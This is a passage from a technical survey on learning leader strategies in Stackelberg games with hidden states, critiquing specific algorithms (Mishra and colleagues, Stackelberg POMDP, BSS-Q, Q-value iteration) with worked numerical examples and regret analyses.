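Any programmer would catch the missing discount factor. The wrong weighting is more serious because it changes the leader's choice. In the last period at even odds, the 2/3 mixture is worth 2.83 to the leader and D1 for certain is worth 2.50. Under the printed weighting, which is correct only if the follower's action is independent of the state, the mixture's value is only 2.25. A leader using this weighting would switch to D1 at a belief of about 0.41 instead of the correct threshold of 5/8. Mishra and colleagues also print a correct formula for the leader's value, which averages over state and action together, but their pseudocode computes the value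 from the Q-values.

### Finding the follower's reply

Step 2 of the outer algorithm solves the follower's fixed-point equation. Mishra and colleagues use a neural network that outputs the follower's action probabilities and train it by policy gradient, adjusting it in small steps that raise the follower's expected Q-value. The Q-value depends on the expected prescription, so they recompute the Q-value and repeat until the prescription stops changing.

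They give no proof that it will stop. In the two-period game with a fixed state, no reply is consistent when D1 has probability 0.63. A gradient method will still drift from either side towards playing A1 in state 0 with probability 3/5 and hover there, so its output will look like a solution.

There can also be more than one solution. With the switching state, even odds and a probability of 0.7 on D1, two different replies are consistent.

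| What the leader expects | State 0 follower's total from A1 | State 0 follower's total from A2 | Leader's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 in state 0, A1 in state 1 | 1.64 | 1.74 | 4.82 |
| A1 in both states | 1.64 | 1.54 | 3.60 |

In the first row, the follower in state 0 gains by revealing its state, because the state will probably be 1 next period and a leader who knows this will play D1 for certain, which the follower prefers. In the second row, the leader expects the follower never to play A2, so Bayes' rule does not determine the leader's belief after A2. Vasal's rule for such cases keeps the belief at 1/2, and A2 brings the follower no later reward.

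The reply a program finds depends on how it searches. A neural network rarely outputs a probability of exactly 0. If the leader expects even a small chance of A2 in state 0, A2 becomes the better choice and the gradient leads to the first row. A program that tries only pure prescriptions could stop at the second row, and the leader would then lose 1.22. Mishra and colleagues do not discuss the choice between solutions.

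Their description of this step also has a misprint that would matter in code. In the planning section's fixed-point equation, the expected prescription stays fixed while the follower considers alternatives. The learning section's version maximises over the expected prescription and the alternatives together. A follower solving that version could choose how the leader will interpret its actions, which would give the follower the power to commit as well as the leader.

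### The leader's greedy step

Step 3 rests on Mishra and colleagues' mistaken claim that the leader's best strategy is always pure, so it misses mixtures such as the 2/3 commitment. The usual definition of a security game allows mixing. *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (2020), for example, defines the defender's problem as computing a mixed strategy against an attacker who knows the strategy.

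The restriction substantially lowers the leader's payoff in the switching game. With Vasal's tables, even odds and two periods, a leader that considers only D1 and D2 earns 4.00 by playing D1 twice. The best mixed commitment earns 4.89. It plays D1 with probability 11/15 in the first period, the highest probability at which the state 0 follower will still reveal itself.

With two actions, the repair is simple because the outer algorithm already computes a reply for each commitment. The program can try a range of probabilities for D1 and keep the best one. In the one-period game with the state known to be 0, trying probabilities in steps of 0.1 gives a best probability of 0.6 and a payoff of 3.6, close to the maximum of 3.67. With many actions, a grid over mixtures grows as quickly as a grid over beliefs, so the program would need a better search.

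### How far the guarantee goes

Mishra and colleagues prove that their algorithm's strategies form an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its strategy. They calculate the leader's gain assuming that the follower replies to the changed strategy.

The proof starts from a lemma that the particle filter changes the computed values by at most a small error, which shrinks as the number of particles grows. The strategies in the last period are therefore optimal up to that error. One period earlier, the same kind of error arises again, and the discounted error from the last period adds to it. Mishra and colleagues bound the total by multiplying the error by 1 + δ for each period they step back.

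At a discount factor of 0.6, nine steps multiply the error by 1.6 to the ninth power, or about 69. If the last period's error is 0.01, the bound for the first period of a ten-period game is 0.69. This exceeds the 0.50 gap between the period-by-period equilibrium of the two-period game, worth 4.70, and the best plan that opens with D1 for certain, so the bound is too loose to distinguish them.

The bound doesn't have to grow like this. If the lemma's error is at most ε in every period, the same steps give a total of ε + 0.6ε + 0.36ε and so on, which never exceeds 2.5ε. Rewriting the last lines of the proof would be enough to show this.

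The lemma itself is a bigger problem. Mishra and colleagues omit its proof and say that it follows from the Chernoff–Hoeffding bounds, which limit the probability that an average of independent samples is far from the true mean. They leave the details to an online version, but the reference they give is to a 1995 paper by other authors on the bounds. The bounds do limit the error in the belief. With 1,000 particles, the estimate misses the true probability by more than 0.05 at most 1.3% of the time. But even a small error in the belief can cause a large error in the follower's value, which is not a continuous function of the belief. In the last period of the running example, the value jumps by 1/3 in both states at a belief of 5/8. When the true belief is 5/8, about half of the estimates fall on the wrong side of the jump, however many particles there are.

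A later step of the proof fails for a related reason. It assumes that the follower's value is at least as high at the true belief as at the estimated one, because the first is optimal. But the belief is the leader's, and making it more accurate doesn't always help the follower. A follower in state 0 gains when the filter's error pushes the leader's belief above 5/8.

Even if the lemma were sound, the theorem would cover only the error from the filter. The program also makes errors because it draws a limited number of samples, interpolates between grid points and trains a neural network that may not reach a solution. The theorem has another gap because the recursion's equilibrium need not exist. The leader's half of the theorem also lets the leader change its strategy for the whole rest of the game, so the plan worth 5.03 is a counterexample to it, as it is to Vasal's theorem.

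### The experiment

Mishra and colleagues test the algorithm on one game with two states, two actions for each player and a discount factor of 0.6. The state switches with probability 0.9 each period. They plot three curves against the belief: the probability that the follower takes one of its actions in each of the two states, and the probability that the leader takes one of its own. They also plot the solution computed with known transition probabilities. The curves coincide, and Mishra and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is accurate.

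They do not try a larger game. They also do not report the number of particles or passes, the learning rate, the grid spacing or any measure of error, so readers cannot tell how much sampling the agreement took. The state never changes in Vasal's published example, so its curves could not serve as the comparison, and the authors must have solved the switching game separately.

The same payoff table is printed for both states, which raises a more basic doubt. If the program used the state 0 payoffs in both states, the exact solution would be the same at every belief, with the leader playing D1 with probability 2/3 and the follower playing A2 in both states. A leader limited to pure strategies would commit to D2 at every belief. In either case, all three curves would be flat.

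Such a game could not reveal the mistakes described above, because it would test little besides the averaging of rewards. The leader's rewards are the same in both states, so it doesn't matter whether the program weights them by the old belief or the revised one. The follower does the same thing in both states, so its action carries no information, and running the filter's steps in the wrong order would do no harm.

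The second table may well be a copying error, because Mishra and colleagues present the game as Vasal's. If the program used Vasal's payoffs, the experiment did test belief tracking, though on a very small game. Even then, the test would be easy to pass if the strategies were pure, because the learned curve matches the computed one whenever the program ranks two actions correctly. A repeat of the experiment should use Vasal's two tables and check whether the program reaches 4.89 in the two-period game, which no pure strategy does.

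### What the simulator has to reveal

Mishra and colleagues call the method model-free because the players never write down the transition probabilities. But the program must be able to put the simulated game in any state, try any pair of actions, and observe the next state and both players' rewards. The leader in the game sees only the actions. A guard, for example, cannot set a burglar's determination, have the burglar attempt repeated thefts, or observe how much the burglar values each one.

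The method is therefore better described as planning by sampling. It can train a leader for a game that already has a simulator, and the leader then plays without seeing the state. *Towards Principled AI Agents with Decentralized and Asymmetric Information*, a thesis on learning with hidden states, similarly says that robots are often trained with privileged information that is missing at test time. The simulator's accuracy limits how good the policy can be, and in a security game the follower's goals are the hardest part to simulate.

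Planning also makes the leader's belief easier to compute than it would be in the field. Subramanian (2020), in *Reinforcement learning in partially observed and multi-agent systems*, notes that a learner usually cannot compute a belief because it does not know how likely each observation is in each state. In Mishra and colleagues' program, the observation is the follower's action, and the prescription being tested gives its probability in each state, so the filter can use that probability directly. Against a real follower, the leader would have only the computed prescription, and its belief would be wrong if the follower behaved differently.

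Since this simulator can be called at any state and actions, small games can be solved with much less computation by estimating the model first. The running example has eight combinations of state and actions. A thousand calls for each, 8,000 in total, would give both payoff tables exactly and every switching probability to within about 0.01. The known-model recursion could then solve the game using the exact belief update, without particles.

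The algorithm as printed draws new samples for every belief and every expected prescription, although the transitions depend on neither. A grid with steps of 0.1 has 11 beliefs and 121 prescriptions, so 1,000 passes would take about 10.6 million simulator calls per period. The filter needs another call for each particle it moves, which adds about 16 billion calls per period with 1,000 particles.

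Sampling would have an advantage in games with too many states to list. But the outer algorithm needs a grid over beliefs, which becomes unmanageable at around ten states, long before a table of transition probabilities does. To benefit from the simulator, the method would have to replace the grid with something that generalises from one belief to another, such as a neural network that takes the belief as input.

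The authors do not appear to have published a correction or a larger test. CPS-VO's *Biblio*, an online bibliography, lists the learning paper at a 2020 control conference and Vasal's recursion at another in 2022, so the method for unknown transitions was presented at a conference before the recursion it is based on. Vasal's 2022 revision of the recursion again assumes known transition probabilities. It also allows several followers, in which case the inner algorithm would have to loop over each follower's prescription as well.

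Other researchers have dropped the simulator but kept the state visible. In *Provably Efficient Model-Free RL in Leader-Follower MDP with Linear Function Approximation* (Ghosh, 2023), the leader and the follower learn from the rewards of the states and actions they encounter. Ghosh contrasts this with earlier work that gave the leader a best-response oracle, which returns the follower's best reply to any commitment the leader asks about. Mishra and colleagues' simulator gives the leader more than an oracle would, because it returns the follower's payoffs, from which the program can compute every best reply.

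## Training the leader's policy against followers that respond

Mishra and colleagues' algorithm solves a separate problem at every belief, and each time it must find a follower reply that matches what the leader expects. Other methods optimise the leader's whole strategy, or policy. They try a policy, compute a simulated follower's response, score the leader's result and adjust the policy. Each policy is a fixed rule that maps past actions to the leader's next action, so finding the follower's response is an ordinary optimisation problem with no fixed point to find. Because the policy covers the whole game, these methods aim at full commitment.

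In the two-period running example, with even odds and a fixed state, a leader policy consists of five probabilities of playing D1, one for the first period and one for each of the four histories that can precede the second. The follower has eight plans in each state (a first action, and a second action after D1 and after D2), so it can compare them all. The best choice of these probabilities gives the plan worth 5.03, which the period-by-period recursion cannot reach. Without computing any beliefs, the search finds that playing D2 after A2 scores well on average over the two states.

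The list of probabilities grows quickly and has 349,525 entries for a ten-period game. Longer games therefore need a compact rule, such as a neural network, and the search can then find only the best policy the network can express.

### The Stackelberg POMDP

*Stackelberg POMDP* (Brero, Eden and colleagues, 2024; revised October 2026) turns the leader's problem into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem with one decision-maker who cannot see the whole state. Each training episode has two phases.

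1. In the response phase, a follower algorithm puts questions to the leader. Each question is a history that the leader could see in the game, and the leader answers with an action drawn from its policy. After a limited number of questions the algorithm returns a strategy for the followers. The leader earns nothing in this phase.
2. In the reward phase, the game starts afresh and is played once. The followers use the strategies just found, and the leader collects its rewards.

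The hidden state of the POMDP includes everything the follower algorithm has stored so far, so to the leader, a follower who is still learning is part of an environment with fixed rules. The hidden state also includes each follower's private type, which the game draws and the follower's strategy can depend on. The leader sees only what it would see in real play.

Brero and colleagues prove that every leader strategy in the original game corresponds to a policy in the POMDP with the same expected reward, and vice versa. In the response phase, the follower algorithm runs on the leader's answers, so it produces the same follower strategies as it would if the leader committed to the corresponding strategy. In the reward phase, the leader plays the game again against those follower strategies, and only this phase counts toward the reward. An optimal policy of the POMDP is therefore an optimal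 commitment against that follower algorithm.

The theorem covers only memoryless policies, which always give the same answer to the same question. The leader can still use the history of the game, because each question is a full history, but its answers can't depend on earlier questions.

Brero and colleagues train the leader with PPO, a standard method that adjusts a policy in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected. A second network, the critic, estimates how well the leader is doing. During training, the critic can take the followers' types and what they have learned so far as input, but the leader's own network cannot, so the trained leader can play without access to the hidden state.

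### Keeping the leader to one policy

If the leader could tell the two phases apart, it would promise one policy during the questions and then play another. Brero and colleagues show this in a five-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get −1 if they both cooperate and −2 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. The leader sees only the follower's previous action. When it could also see which phase it was in, the leader did the same thing in all 25 runs: during the questions it promised to retaliate against defection, then it defected in every round against a follower who cooperated, earning 0 per round.

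Without that signal, every run ended with the leader getting −0.8 per round. A leader gets exactly this if it defects in the first round and then copies the follower's last move. The follower cooperates despite the opening defection because it loses 7 in total by cooperating throughout and 10 by always defecting.

In the running example, a phase-aware leader could announce the 5.03 plan and then play D1 in both periods. The follower, still using its reply to the announced plan, would play A2 in state 0 and A1 in state 1, and the leader would score 5.60. That is the highest payoff in both tables, and the leader could not earn it with any plan it actually followed.

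Rewarding the leader while the follower is still learning its response can also fail. Brero and colleagues test this in a game where one outcome gives the leader 2 but gives the follower almost no reason to learn it, while another gives the leader 1 and the follower 2. All 25 leaders reached 2 when only the final play counted, but only 5 did when rewards earned during the follower's learning counted too. A leader that cares about the adjustment period may want those rewards included, but this changes the problem being solved.

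The other shortcut is to drop the response phase from the leader's updates because it brings no reward. In a one-round test, the follower asks once what the leader will do and copies the answer. Playing 1 reduces the leader's reward by 1, but the leader gains 2 when the follower plays 1, so it should always play 1. An update based only on the final play includes the loss of 1 but not the leader's effect on the follower. After 1,000 updates from a probability of 1/2, leaders trained on both phases played 1 with probability 0.989, compared with 0.011 for those trained only on the final play.

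### Which followers the method allows

The follower can use any algorithm that learns about the leader only by querying its policy. Brero and colleagues use Q-learners, a network trained in advance to respond to many leaders, and no-regret learners, which end up doing about as well as the best fixed action in hindsight. The followers' responses need not form an equilibrium.

This freedom makes "optimal" a weaker claim. In Brero and colleagues' simplest example, the follower tries each candidate strategy once and keeps the one with the highest payoff. In the one-period game with the state known to be 0, this follower tries A1 once and then A2 once. Checking the four possible pairs of leader draws shows that it settles on A2 exactly when the leader draws D2 in the second trial. If the leader plays D1 with probability q, its expected payoff is then 3 − q. Its best commitment is therefore to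 play D2 for certain, which is worth 3. The mixture with q = 2/3, previously worth 11/3, is no longer better.

A follower who watches 100 draws and responds to the observed frequency is closer to the ideal. Against this follower, the leader does best with q at about 0.55, which earns 3.53. Setting q = 2/3 earns only about 2.6 because roughly half the samples show more than two-thirds D1. The theorem holds in all these cases, but its optimum is the best commitment against the simulated follower. If real followers reason differently, the trained leader may do poorly, and Brero and colleagues list this among the method's main limits.

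### Experiments with private information

In the first set of experiments, the leader sells one item to two buyers without knowing how much each values it. The leader wants the item to go to the buyer who values it more. Before any offers, each buyer sends one of two labels, and the leader then chooses whom to approach first and at what price. The labels have no fixed meaning, so each buyer chooses one based on the offers it expects to follow.

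One case can be checked by hand. Buyer 1 values the item at 0.2 with probability 0.8 and at 1 otherwise, and buyer 2 values it at 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. Always giving the item to the buyer who values it more yields an average value of 0.44. Without labels, a seller can average at most 0.38, because it sometimes sells to buyer 2 when buyer 2 values the item at 0.4 and buyer 1 values it at 1. All 25 training runs reached 0.44.

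| Values each buyer may have | Best possible | Best without labels | Learned, with labels | Runs that reached the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.440 | 0.380 | 0.440 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.722 | 0.667 | 0.722 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.708 | 0.667 | 0.706 | 88% |
| 5 | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.690 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.694 | 0.650 | 0.684 | 0% |

The last two columns use the best policy found at any point in each run, which slightly overstates the method's performance. With five values per buyer, none of the final policies achieved the best possible result. Two labels also carry a smaller share of the information as the number of values grows.

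In the second set, the leader is an online platform and the followers are two sellers who set prices by Q-learning. The sellers have the same cost, either 1.0 or 1.5, which they know and the platform does not. The platform commits to a rule for which sellers to display, based only on the prices they post. Its goal is to maximise consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay.

| Display rule | Surplus at cost 1.0 | Surplus at cost 1.5 | Average |
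|---|---|---|---|
| Show any seller priced at 1.55 or less | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Show any seller at 1.31 or less; above that, only the cheaper one, up to 1.55 | 0.828 | 0.643 | 0.736 |
| Learned, mean of 25 runs | 0.805 | 0.590 | 0.697 |
| Learned, median | 0.843 | 0.643 | 0.743 |
| Best of 10,000 random rules | 0.514 | 0.413 | 0.464 |

The best learned rules led low-cost sellers to charge 1.31 and high-cost sellers to charge 1.55, so the prices revealed the cost. But five of the 25 runs scored 0.58 or lower, worse than the plain cap. The theorem gives the value of the best policy but doesn't guarantee that PPO finds it.

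The rule in the table's second row works because there are two sellers. If a low-cost seller raises its price to 1.55 while its rival stays at 1.31, the platform stops displaying it. A lone seller would always have the lowest price, so the platform would display it at any price up to 1.55, and by the paper's demand formula it would charge 1.55 at either cost. A leader with a single follower can't compare that follower's behaviour with a rival's, so it has to discourage imitation through its own later actions, as in the 5.03 plan.

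Both sets of experiments restrict the leader to deterministic commitments, so the program can store each answer and reuse it. The buyer experiments then need at most eight different answers per episode, and the platform experiments at most 120. In the running example, this restriction would considerably reduce the leader's payoff. The best deterministic two-period plan is to play D1 throughout, which earns 4.00.

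A third experiment tests scale. Two agents each play the arcade game *Space Invaders* and trade scarce ammunition, which is worth more to the buyer. The average price is 0.656 when the seller commits first and 0.235 when the buyer does.

### What the response procedure has to satisfy

In *Oracles & Followers*, Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2023) separate the conditions on the follower from the method used to train the leader. They call the followers' response procedure an oracle. Their Lemma 1 shows that an optimal solution to the training problem is a Stackelberg equilibrium if the problem computes the followers' best response to each leader policy and scores the leader against that response. The lemma does not cover the AI Economist, a system that trains tax policies, because it does not train the followers until they settle on a best response.

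Theorem 1 also requires the oracle to use only the leader policy's answers to questions. The leader's problem can then be written as a POMDP, with the questions at the start of each episode, so reinforcement learning can be applied to it. An oracle that uses the policy's probabilities directly, as the textbook follower does, doesn't meet this requirement. Lemma 1 still applies to it, but the leader must then be trained with a method that compares whole policies, such as evolutionary search.

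Gerstgrasser and Parkes show why with a game in which the follower responds instantly and the leader never sees the questions. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader cooperates** | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Leader defects** | −1, −3 | −3, −2 |

The game repeats, and each player remembers only the other's last action. The leader's best policy is to copy the follower's last action, in which case the follower cooperates every time and the leader gets 0. Under every other rule, the follower always defects.

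A learner judges its responses by what happened after each defection. It got −2 when it cooperated and −3 when it retaliated, so it learns not to retaliate. The benefit of retaliation would appear under the copying policy, but the follower never defects against that policy, so the leader never retaliates and has no examples to learn from. Q-learning and basic policy-gradient methods therefore end at −2 per round. If the episode includes the question "what do you do after a defection?", a whole game of cooperation follows the answer "defect", and the learner can credit that answer for the cooperation.

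The 5.03 plan depends on the same kind of action, the promised D2 after A2. A method that values each period's action only by the rewards that follow it will drop this promise, so learning Q-values backwards, as Mishra and colleagues do, targets 4.70, while training whole policies targets 5.03.

The follower's queries make episodes long, and Gerstgrasser and Parkes shorten them by training the follower in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, this follower queries what the leader does at the start, after cooperation and after defection, then adapts without further learning. On 12 two-action games of ten rounds each, this approach settled after about 50,000 steps of play. An earlier method with similar final scores reported results at 1.28 billion steps, and a method with a Q-learning follower needed at least 500,000 and often had not finished by two million.

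Keeping a follower's old strategy between leader updates may also save computation, but in one of their tests it left both players stuck on the follower's preferred outcome.

Their definitions allow players to have different observations, so the theorem extends to a state that only the follower sees. But their followers have no private types. The experiments on hidden values and costs come from Brero and colleagues.

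### Learning Q-values for several attacker types

Other researchers keep the Q-values and add uncertainty about the follower. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games* (Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) studies a defender who keeps moving a computer system between configurations so that what an attacker has learned about it becomes outdated. Both players see the configuration. Only the attacker knows its own type, but the defender knows the probability of each type in each configuration.

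Sengupta and Kambhampati's algorithm, BSS-Q, draws an attacker type, lets both players act in a simulator, and updates the Q-values of the defender and of that type. It then treats the Q-values for the current configuration as the payoffs of a one-period game against an attacker of unknown type, solves that game, and uses the solution as the defender's new strategy in that configuration. It has to solve the game for all types at once, because a strategy adjusted for one type may change what the others do. They report that this took under a second even with more than 300 possible attacks.

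The algorithm draws a new attacker type at every step, so the defender cannot infer the current type from past attacks. Sengupta and Kambhampati say that a defender facing real attackers should update its probabilities for the attacker types after each action, but they consider learning from real attackers impractical and simulate them instead.

In the running example, this means playing the 2/3 mixture in both periods. That still earns 4.53 if the same follower stays for both, because the follower's actions don't affect later play, so it has no reason to imitate. This is more than the 3.33 from acting naively on the evidence, but less than the 4.70 from planning for imitation.

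Sengupta and Kambhampati state that BSS-Q converges to a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. If that equilibrium is meant to be the best full commitment, the centipede game is a problem for the claim, because solving each state separately fails in that game in the same way as the backward induction that Dibangoye and colleagues examined.

### Followers who ignore the future

The conflict between states disappears if followers are myopic. *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) makes this assumption for a leader with several followers. Everyone sees the state, and the leader knows all the reward functions but not the transition probabilities. The paper's example is an established firm facing new entrants who aren't sure it will still be there next year.

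The algorithm works backwards through the periods. It fits the leader's Q-values to past data by regression, then solves a one-period game in each state, where the leader's payoffs are its Q-values and the followers' payoffs are their immediate rewards. Working backwards is valid because the leader's later plans cannot change what a myopic follower does now. To make the leader explore, the algorithm raises the Q-values of actions it has rarely tried. When it learns from a fixed data set, it lowers them instead. Zhong and colleagues prove bounds on the reward lost during learning.

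Assuming a myopic follower would also turn the game with a hidden state into an ordinary POMDP for the leader. But in the running example, the solution that earns 4.83 against a myopic follower earns only 3.33 against a farsighted one. Gerstgrasser and Parkes call the assumption a significant limitation.

### When the values never settle

If followers plan ahead and the game has no last period, a program has to repeat the Q-value update until the values stop changing, which may never happen. In *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, Jeong and Lee (2026) study an update in which both players see the state and the follower sees the leader's action before replying. They warn that the update can end in a limit cycle, where the players' choices repeat in a loop, but they neither prove this nor show an example.

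A small example has two states, L and F, and a discount factor of 0.6. Only the leader's choice matters in L, and only the follower's matters in F.

| State | Keep | Send |
|---|---|---|
| **L** (leader chooses) | 1, 2 and stay in L | 0, 0 and move to F |
| **F** (follower chooses) | 0, 1 and stay in F | 3, 0 and move to L |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the leader keeps, the follower prefers to send, because reaching L is worth 3 to it and staying in F is worth 2.5. If the follower sends, the leader also prefers to send, because sending is worth 2.81 to it and keeping is worth 2.5. If the leader sends, the follower prefers to keep. If the follower keeps, the leader prefers to keep too, because it then gets nothing in F.

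Starting from values of zero, the update follows this chain round and round. The choices repeat every six updates:

| Update | 1–3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7–9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader in L | keep | keep | send | send | keep | keep |
| Follower in F | keep | send | send | keep | keep | send |

The leader's value in F swings between about 0.6 and 4.5 and never settles. When the follower's two options are nearly equal, a tiny change in the follower's values switches its action, which moves the leader's value by several points. Discounting shrinks old errors by a factor of 0.6 at each update, but each update also creates this jump again.

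Since n updates solve the game with n periods left, the cycle also means that the best opening depends on the exact length of the game, however long it is. A stable commitment does exist, in which the leader sends from L with probability 1/9 in every period. The follower is then just willing to send, and the leader earns 2.55 from L instead of the 2.5 it gets by always keeping. The update misses this commitment because the follower has no choice in L, so mixing there never scores higher than the better of the two actions.

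This cannot happen in zero-sum games. *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (2022) proves that the update there is a contraction, which means it brings any two sets of values closer together, so repeating it leads to a single answer. For general-sum games, *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games* (2013) reports an example in which ordinary value iteration does not converge to a Nash equilibrium, although the finite-horizon version works.

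Jeong and Lee's positive result is an error bound. With rewards no larger than 1 in size and a discount factor γ, the leader's Q-values after k updates differ from their equilibrium values by at most

6γᵏ/(1 − γ) + 3ε/(1 − γ)

Here ε limits how much either player's value can depend on the other's choice. The first term vanishes as k grows, but the second does not. Q-values can never differ by more than 2/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if ε is below 2/3, which means each player's value depends little on the other's choice. The bound also requires equilibrium values to exist, and the two-state game has none.

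The update converges in their numerical test, but this was almost guaranteed because the game has a single state. Future rewards therefore add the same amount to the value of every action, so from the first update on, the players' choices depend only on the immediate rewards.

*Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (2024) avoids the loop by evaluating each leader policy against the follower's full response to it and accepting only changes that don't make the leader worse off in any state.

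## What the leader must observe to learn from interaction

A leader without a simulator has to learn from its own play. It announces a commitment, sees how the follower responds, and loses reward with every bad commitment. Whether it can find its best commitment this way depends mostly on what it sees at the end of each round.

### When two models look the same

If two models of the follower predict the same observations under every commitment the leader tries, the leader cannot tell them apart, however long it plays. Statisticians say that such data do not identify the model.

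In the running example, suppose that a new, myopic follower arrives each round. The leader knows both of Vasal's payoff tables but not p, which is now the share of followers in state 1. It should play the 2/3 mixture if p is at most 5/8 and D1 for certain if p is larger, so it needs to know whether p exceeds 5/8.

If the leader plays D1 every round, every follower answers A1, so the leader sees the same replies whether p is 0.55 or 0.7. At p = 0.55 it should be mixing, and it loses 0.2 a round by not doing so. If the leader plays D1 with any positive probability up to 2/3, each reply reveals the follower's state, so the share of A1 replies approaches p.

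| What the leader sees after each round | If it plays D1 for certain | If it plays the 2/3 mixture |
|---|---|---|
| The follower's action | nothing about p | the share of A1 replies approaches p |
| The follower's action and its own reward | its average reward approaches 2 + p | it learns each follower's state |
| The follower's state | the share of state 1 approaches p | the share of state 1 approaches p |

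The leader can get stuck only in the top left cell, where it plays D1 and sees only actions. To find out whether D1 is right, it has to stop playing D1 for a while. A shopkeeper who counts the till every evening learns p while playing D1, and so does a guard who finds out afterwards what kind of burglar came.

The leader does not have to identify everything about the follower's payoffs, though. Multiplying them all by ten would not change the follower's reply to any commitment, so the leader could not detect the difference and would not need to.

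### The price of a probe

A probe is a commitment the leader makes to gain information. If p is 0.7, D1 for certain earns 2.7 a round and the 2/3 mixture earns 2.5, so each probe lowers the leader's payoff by 0.2. A probability of 0.65, a little below the threshold, lowers it by 0.24. Lower probabilities reveal the state equally well but lower the payoff more.

The leader must then decide whether the share of A1 it has seen is convincingly above 5/8. After 100 probes, with a total loss of 20, the share must exceed about 0.705 to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the true p is 0.7, the leader passes this test a little under half the time, and it needs about 250 probes for an 80% chance of passing.

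| True p | Loss per probe | Probes for an 80% chance | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.47 | about 40 | about 20 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | about 250 | about 50 |
| 0.65 | 0.07 | about 2,300 | about 150 |

A loss of 50 is large in a game of 300 rounds but small in one of 10,000, where a leader who never probes loses 2,000 if p = 0.55.

A leader who always plays whatever looks best so far can get stuck, but only if its first guess for p is above 5/8. It then plays D1, sees only A1 and never learns whether the guess is wrong. If its first guess is below 5/8, it mixes, sees informative replies and corrects the guess if it is wrong.

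The table also shows that when p is half as far from 5/8, the leader loses half as much on each probe but needs four times as many probes, so its total loss doubles. Over T rounds, the worst p is one that the leader can only just tell from 5/8 by the end. Its distance from 5/8 is proportional to 1/√T, and so is the loss per round, so regret grows in proportion to √T. The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero, as it does for any no-regret algorithm.

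The √T rate depends on the revealing commitment being almost as good as D1 when p is close to 5/8. If the only informative commitment reduced the leader's payoff by a fixed amount each time it was used, the same reasoning would give a loss of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the loss would be 10,000 instead of 1,000.

*Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) gives two regret rates for a principal who pays an agent according to results and sees only those results. When a new type of agent can arrive each round, regret is of order T^(2/3), and no algorithm can improve on that rate. When one hidden type stays throughout, the rate falls to √T, up to logarithmic factors, because the principal can narrow in on the single payment at which that agent starts to make an effort.

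*Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives a general way to choose probes. The leader knows the form of the follower's cost function but not its parameters. Each round, it picks the action with the highest Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the follower's reply depends on the unknown parameters. A second version trades this information against the leader's own costs. In the running example, playing D1 for certain gives no information about p, and all the revealing mixtures give the same amount, so the leader should choose the revealing mixture with the lowest cost to itself.

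The followers in that work are noisy. They choose better actions more often but not always, and a rationality coefficient sets how often. This noise can let a leader learn about p while playing only D1. With a coefficient of 2, a follower answers D1 with A2 about 12% of the time in state 0 and about 2% of the time in state 1, so the share of A2 is 4.8% if p is 0.7 and 5.6% if p is 5/8. The leader must know the coefficient, and it needs about 2,500 rounds for an even chance of telling these two values of p apart, compared with about 110 probes of a perfectly rational follower.

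### Finding the follower's thresholds

So far the leader has known the payoff tables. Now suppose it knows that the state is always 0 but not the follower's payoffs, so it has to find the probability of D1 at which the follower switches from A2 to A1. It can search by halving: it tries 0.5 and sees A2, then tries 0.75 and sees A1, then 0.625, and so on. After seven rounds, it knows that the threshold lies between 0.664 and 0.672. The leader loses 6.1 in total during the search, almost all of it in the three tries above the threshold, at about 2 each. If it plays 0.664 from then on, it loses less than 0.003 a round.

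With more than two leader actions, a commitment is a point in a multidimensional space. This space divides into best-response regions, in each of which the follower gives the same reply. The leader's payoff therefore changes smoothly within a region but can jump at the borders. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) explains that a leader who can ask for the follower's best response to any commitment can map these regions and then compute a nearly optimal commitment. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala began this line of work in 2009, and Peng and co-authors continued it in 2019.

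The number of leader actions limits this method. A region that covers a tenth of the range in each dimension takes up a tenth of a line but only one ten-billionth of a ten-dimensional space, so a leader who tries random commitments in ten dimensions would almost never land in it. Peng and co-authors proved that, in the worst case, the number of questions must grow exponentially with the number of leader actions, even with a single follower type.

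Earlier algorithms also needed restrictive assumptions, such as a minimum size for every region. In *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024) removed these assumptions and accounted for the fact, overlooked in earlier work, that a real leader can only announce probabilities with a limited number of digits. This precision affects both how many questions an algorithm needs and how likely it is to finish. An algorithm that ignores it may need exponentially many questions.

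Hidden types add less difficulty than the number of conceivable response patterns suggests. Twenty types with two actions each have about a million such patterns, but if the leader has only two actions, each type switches at most once as the probability of D1 rises from 0 to 1. The thresholds therefore divide the line into at most 21 regions. In *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Personnat, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that, for a fixed number of leader actions, the number of regions grows only polynomially with the number of types, follower actions and followers.

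All these methods need a follower who responds to the leader's current commitment. Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025), in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, study a follower who responds to the average of the leader's past play. Suppose the leader has played D1 with probability 0.5 for 100 rounds in state 0 and wants to see what the follower does when that probability is above 2/3. The leader has to play D1 for certain for about 50 rounds before the average reaches 2/3, and after 1,000 rounds at 0.5 it would need 500. It earns 4 a round while it waits, because the follower is still playing A2, but it learns very slowly. Earlier work showed that finding even an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium against such a follower can take exponentially many rounds.

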